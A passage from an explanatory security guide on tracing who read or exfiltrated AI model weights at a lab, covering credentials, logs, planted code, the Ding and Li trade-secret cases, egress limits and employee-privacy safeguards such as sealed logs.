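An ordinary SSH key is a file that someone can copy, while a hardware-bound key stays inside a chip in the laptop or in a security key that plugs into it. The chip signs each login without revealing the key, so a login shows that somebody had the chip or controlled the machine it was attached to. When Maya registers the key, the login service should request an attestation, the manufacturer's signed statement that the chip created the key. Otherwise she could register an ordinary key file, and nobody could tell the difference from the log.

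Many of these keys also require a touch, which shows that a person was present but not which person. A PIN or fingerprint narrows down who it was, but many devices accept a PIN when the fingerprint fails. None of this protects Maya against malicious software on her own laptop, which can wait for her next touch and use it to approve a different login.

The laptop's own records can show when someone unlocked it, which network it was on and whether a remote-control program was running. They are good evidence if management software copies them to another machine promptly. If they exist only on the laptop, the person under investigation may have deleted them.

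Building records can place Maya near the laptop, but a badge record shows only where the badge was. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025) against Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, describes how a colleague scanned Ding's badge at his US office on three days in December 2023 while Ding was in China. Google's investigators discovered this from video of the entrance, and the colleague told Google that Ding had asked for the scans. Video is harder to fake than a badge scan, but it shows who came through a door, not who typed a command, and many sites overwrite it within weeks.

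Interviews can reveal things that logs don't record, such as why someone wanted a file. An innocent person can often explain a strange read in a minute by pointing to an experiment plan. But investigators should check the answers. According to the indictment, Ding told an investigator on 8 December that he had uploaded some files as evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He didn't mention the more than 1,000 files he had uploaded earlier, which Google hadn't yet found. Even a confession can be false, so an investigator should hold back some details, such as where the copy went, and see whether the person knows them.

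These additions are most useful when they come from separate systems. If someone controls the laptop, the fingerprint check, unlock record and login can all be wrong together, but an entrance camera doesn't depend on the laptop.

### Borrowed credentials and open sessions

If someone stole Maya's key, the thief's login will probably differ from her usual ones. The address or device may be new, her account may have sessions from two cities at once, or her own laptop may have been off at the time. A forged scheduler credential may leave no login at all. Hardware-bound keys and short-lived certificates make key theft harder, as does refusing logins from devices the site doesn't manage.

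A lent credential leaves similar signs, but its owner may not want to admit to lending it. Suppose Piotr has waited a week for cluster access, and Maya gives him her security key and PIN. When an investigator asks about the read, both have a reason to keep quiet. Their messages may reveal the loan, and so may commands that fit his project better than hers. Approving access requests quickly is probably the most effective measure, since people then don't need to borrow credentials.

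Misuse of an open session is harder to detect because the job comes from the named person's own device. If Maya leaves her laptop unlocked at 17:55 and Lena uses it to submit a job at 18:05, the certificate, address and session are all Maya's. Investigators need other evidence, such as video of Maya leaving the building, or ten idle minutes followed by commands she never uses. Automatic locking helps prevent this. Many clusters don't authenticate users again after login, but a site can require a fresh touch and PIN whenever someone submits a job that can read weights.

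A second person's approval helps against both borrowed credentials and open sessions. If Tomas has to approve Maya's job before it can open a checkpoint, someone else using her account needs his approval too, and he can ask her in person whether she submitted the job. He should approve it from his own device. The approval should include a hash of the script and a list of the files the job may open, so that nobody can change the script afterwards. This works only if the approver reads the request. Someone who approves 40 jobs a day probably doesn't, so a site should require approval for only a few kinds of job.

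### Code that a colleague planted

A colleague who plants malicious code in a shared library can make Maya's job read the weights. They could also plant it in one of her start-up files, which run automatically when she logs in or starts a program. Even a checkpoint can contain code if it is saved in pickle, Python's traditional format for saved objects, which allows instructions that run when a program loads the file. PyTorch, a widely used training framework, has restricted these instructions by default since version 2.6, but users can turn the restriction off. Other formats, such as safetensors, store only the numbers and a description of them.

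To find the person responsible, the investigator needs the hash of every file Maya's job loaded and a record of who last changed each one. If Lena's and Tomas's jobs used the same library that week and also opened a checkpoint they didn't need, the library is the likely cause. A copy in a directory that Maya can't read also suggests that someone else wanted it.

The investigator can also re-run Maya's job on an isolated machine, with harmless test files in place of the weights. One run should use the library as it was that night, and the other should use a clean copy. If only the run with that night's library opens the extra files, the library is responsible. If neither run opens them, the library could still be responsible, because whoever planted the code may have made it run only on a particular date or machine.

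A guilty person can also blame planted code. An investigator can test that explanation if the site saved the hashes when the job started. Without those hashes, the investigator may be unable to confirm or rule it out if somebody has since updated the library.

The best protection is to have a second person review every change to shared code and to give jobs read-only access to it. Nobody should be able to write to another person's start-up files. When investigators find planted code, they restart the trace from the write that changed the library, instead of from a read, and they need the same records as before.

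### Administrators who can edit the log

An administrator with root can start a job as Maya, enter her session or change her library, and can then edit the records on every machine they control. The edits may leave inconsistencies, such as a line that is missing from the original log but present in a copy on another machine.

A site should therefore separate duties. The people who run the cluster shouldn't run the machine that stores the logs, and nobody should approve their own access to weights. That way, an administrator who reads a checkpoint can't erase the evidence without help. Two people working together still could, and a small lab may not have enough staff to separate these duties. It could pay an outside company to hold the logs.

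The log store should accept new entries but refuse changes to old ones. Some cloud storage has a retention lock that even the customer's most powerful account can't remove before a set date. On ordinary storage, a hash chain can reveal changes. For each new entry, the log store computes

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, entry *n*)

where H is a function that turns any data into a short value, such that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same value. Each hash depends on every entry before it, so changing the entry for 02:14 changes all the later hashes. An intruder who controls the log store could recompute them all. To prevent this, the store should send its latest hash to someone outside, such as an auditor, perhaps every ten minutes. The intruder can then rewrite only entries added since the last hash went out, which is at most ten minutes' worth.

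A hash chain protects entries only after the log store has received them. Someone with root on node n17 can stop its log or invent entries, and the chain will preserve the false entries. Each node should send its entries immediately, with consecutive numbers, and send a short message even when nothing has happened. A missing number or a long silence should raise an alert. If an administrator becomes root at 02:10 and starts tampering a minute later, the node will normally have already sent the record of them becoming root.

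### How Google and xAI identified their insiders

Ding worked on software for Google's AI supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he uploaded confidential files to a personal cloud account between 21 May 2022 and 2 May 2023. He copied their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

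Google did detect a smaller upload that he made to another account on 2 December 2023, which led to the interview six days later. After Google learned that he had appeared at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a Chinese start-up, investigators searched his network activity history. They found the earlier uploads around 29 December, 587 days after the first one. The records needed to identify him apparently existed, but nobody had searched them for those uploads.

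A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. He stole more than 2,000 pages about chips, computer systems and the software that coordinates them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage*. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't proved that Ding knew or intended that his actions would benefit China's government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

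The trade-secret convictions stand. On 1 September, the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison and nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026), but $25,000 according to *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026). Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has sanctioned his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

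xAI, the company that develops the Grok models, detected a suspected theft much faster. In xAI's *Complaint* (2025), it accused Xuechen Li, one of its first 20 or so engineers, of copying trade secrets from his work laptop to personal storage on 25 July 2025. He resigned three days later, having accepted a job at OpenAI. On 11 August, 17 days after the copying, xAI found it in a routine review of logs from software that detects data leaving the company. According to xAI, Li had deleted his browser history and system logs, and admitted this and the copying in meetings where his lawyer was present.

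In September 2025, a judge ordered Li to surrender his devices and accounts temporarily for examination (the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *[Proposed] Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025)). The order also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor until xAI confirmed that its information was gone. It left open whether he could refuse some of the order's demands under his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025) reported that he also faced a criminal investigation. No charges against him appear to have been made public since.

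Neither company mentions cluster logs in its account of how it identified the person. Ding took documents and Li allegedly took source code, both through a work laptop, and the companies identified them from records from the laptop or the company network. The cases therefore provide little evidence about whether a trace from a checkpoint through a scheduler would convince a court. Other thefts may leave no computer record. Prosecutors have charged a former OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Charged With Bugging Conference Room*.

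### Is it worth identifying someone after the weights are gone?

Supporters of attribution argue that insiders steal less when they expect to be identified, and that a lab can limit the damage once it knows whom to stop. Critics answer that nobody can take back a copied checkpoint, so a lab should focus on limiting access to the weights.

Logging evidently didn't deter Ding, and if xAI's allegations are true, it didn't deter Li either. Both worked for companies that monitored data leaving their systems, and both took steps to avoid detection. But people deterred by logging wouldn't appear in a court case, so we can't judge from these cases how well logging deters people. Research on crime generally finds that the likelihood of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Ding uploaded files for nearly a year without anyone stopping him, which would not have made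 getting caught seem likely.

The cases support the argument about limiting damage more strongly. xAI discovered the copying eight days before Li was due to start at OpenAI. OpenAI withdrew its offer after the court order, according to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the law firm Beck Reed Riden. xAI could hardly have obtained that order without knowing whom to name. The FBI searched Ding's home the day before he was due to fly one-way to Beijing. Prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded the secrets to anyone, according to The Wire China.

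But Ding and Li both had plenty of time to pass the files on. Ding had held some of them for 19 months. The court order against Li came 39 days after the alleged copying, and xAI says that on the day it contacted him, he changed the password to the account holding its files, then said he couldn't remember the new one.

Identifying the person who took the files also doesn't show whether anyone else used them. xAI sued OpenAI separately, but the judge dismissed the case in February 2026 because xAI hadn't plausibly alleged that OpenAI itself acquired or used its secrets. Beck Reed Riden points out that by keeping Li out of OpenAI, xAI had also weakened its argument that OpenAI benefited from what he took. The firm adds that even a model's developers can't fully explain how it works, so it may be impossible to connect a stolen file to something the model can do. The judge dismissed an amended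 version of the suit in June (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026), and xAI has appealed (MLex, *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case*, 2026).

Limits on who could read the files wouldn't necessarily have prevented either theft. Google had restricted the documents to employees whose work related to them, and Ding was one of those employees. Li was responsible for components across xAI's entire technology stack. Limits on where data could go might have helped more, because both men moved files from a work laptop to storage their employers didn't control.

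Such limits are especially useful for weights because weights are so large. At 1 gigabit per second, a thief could send Maya's 1.4 TB checkpoint out of the cluster in about three hours. If the site caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits per second, the transfer would take 13 days, or six and a half if the thief first halves the file size by storing the numbers less precisely. An alert that identifies the job and account within an hour would let a responder stop the transfer before even one 5 GB shard had left the cluster. Detection after 17 days, as at xAI, would be too late even with the cap.

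A lab that can make only one improvement should limit access and outgoing data. Without those limits, even a perfect trace may identify someone only after they have the weights. Some people need access to do their work, so the lab also needs a trace of their activity that somebody checks within hours.

### Employee privacy and sealed logs

To attribute reads to people, a site has to record when its researchers log in, from where, and what they run. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a specific purpose for these records and limits them to what is necessary for that purpose. Employers usually can't rely on consent, because employees aren't in a good position to refuse, but they can rely on a legitimate interest in security if it outweighs the effect on staff. They will usually also have to assess the risks in writing before they monitor employees systematically.

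In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights sided with an employee whose employer had monitored his private messages. The court considered whether he had known in advance how extensive the monitoring would be and whether something less intrusive would have worked. In Germany, a company with a works council, which employees elect to represent them, generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff behaviour.

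Employers in the United States have more freedom to monitor their own systems, but some states set conditions. New York requires companies to give new hires written notice of electronic monitoring. California gives employees of larger companies the right to find out what personal information their employer holds about them.

A log of who opened the weights is much less intrusive than screenshots or copies of messages, and more useful for tracing who read them. The site should tell staff what it records and forbid managers from using the records in performance reviews. If people learn that their login times affect their pay, they have a reason to avoid using personal accounts, which would make the trace less reliable and damage trust.

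A site can also hide names behind codes, like those used for an outside reviewer, until investigators need them. As entries arrive, the log store computes each code from the username and a secret key, so Maya might become `u-7c19`. A plain hash of her username wouldn't be enough, because anyone with a staff list could hash every name and look for a match.

No single person should hold the key. The site could divide it between the head of security, a lawyer and a staff representative so that any two of them can recover it. Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method, does this with a straight line whose height at position 0 is the key. Suppose the key is 17. The site picks a random slope, say 5, and gives the three people the line's heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 22, 27 and 32. Any two people can draw the line from their heights and read the key at position 0. One person can't work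 out the key alone, because lines through a single point can have any height at position 0. Real systems use much larger numbers and arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share reveals nothing about the key.

A responder doesn't need Maya's name to stop her job. A small service that maps each code to its account can suspend `u-7c19` on request and record who asked. If the investigator then needs the name, two of the key holders should review the reason and translate only that code. The site should record every such request and tell the person afterwards, unless that would harm the investigation.

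Sealing the log doesn't make people anonymous. If Maya is the only person working on a model, her colleagues can guess who `u-7c19` is. The GDPR also still treats the records as personal data as long as the employer can link them to her. The original logs on the cluster contain real usernames and UIDs, so sealing the central copy achieves little unless the site restricts access to the originals and deletes them soon after copying them.
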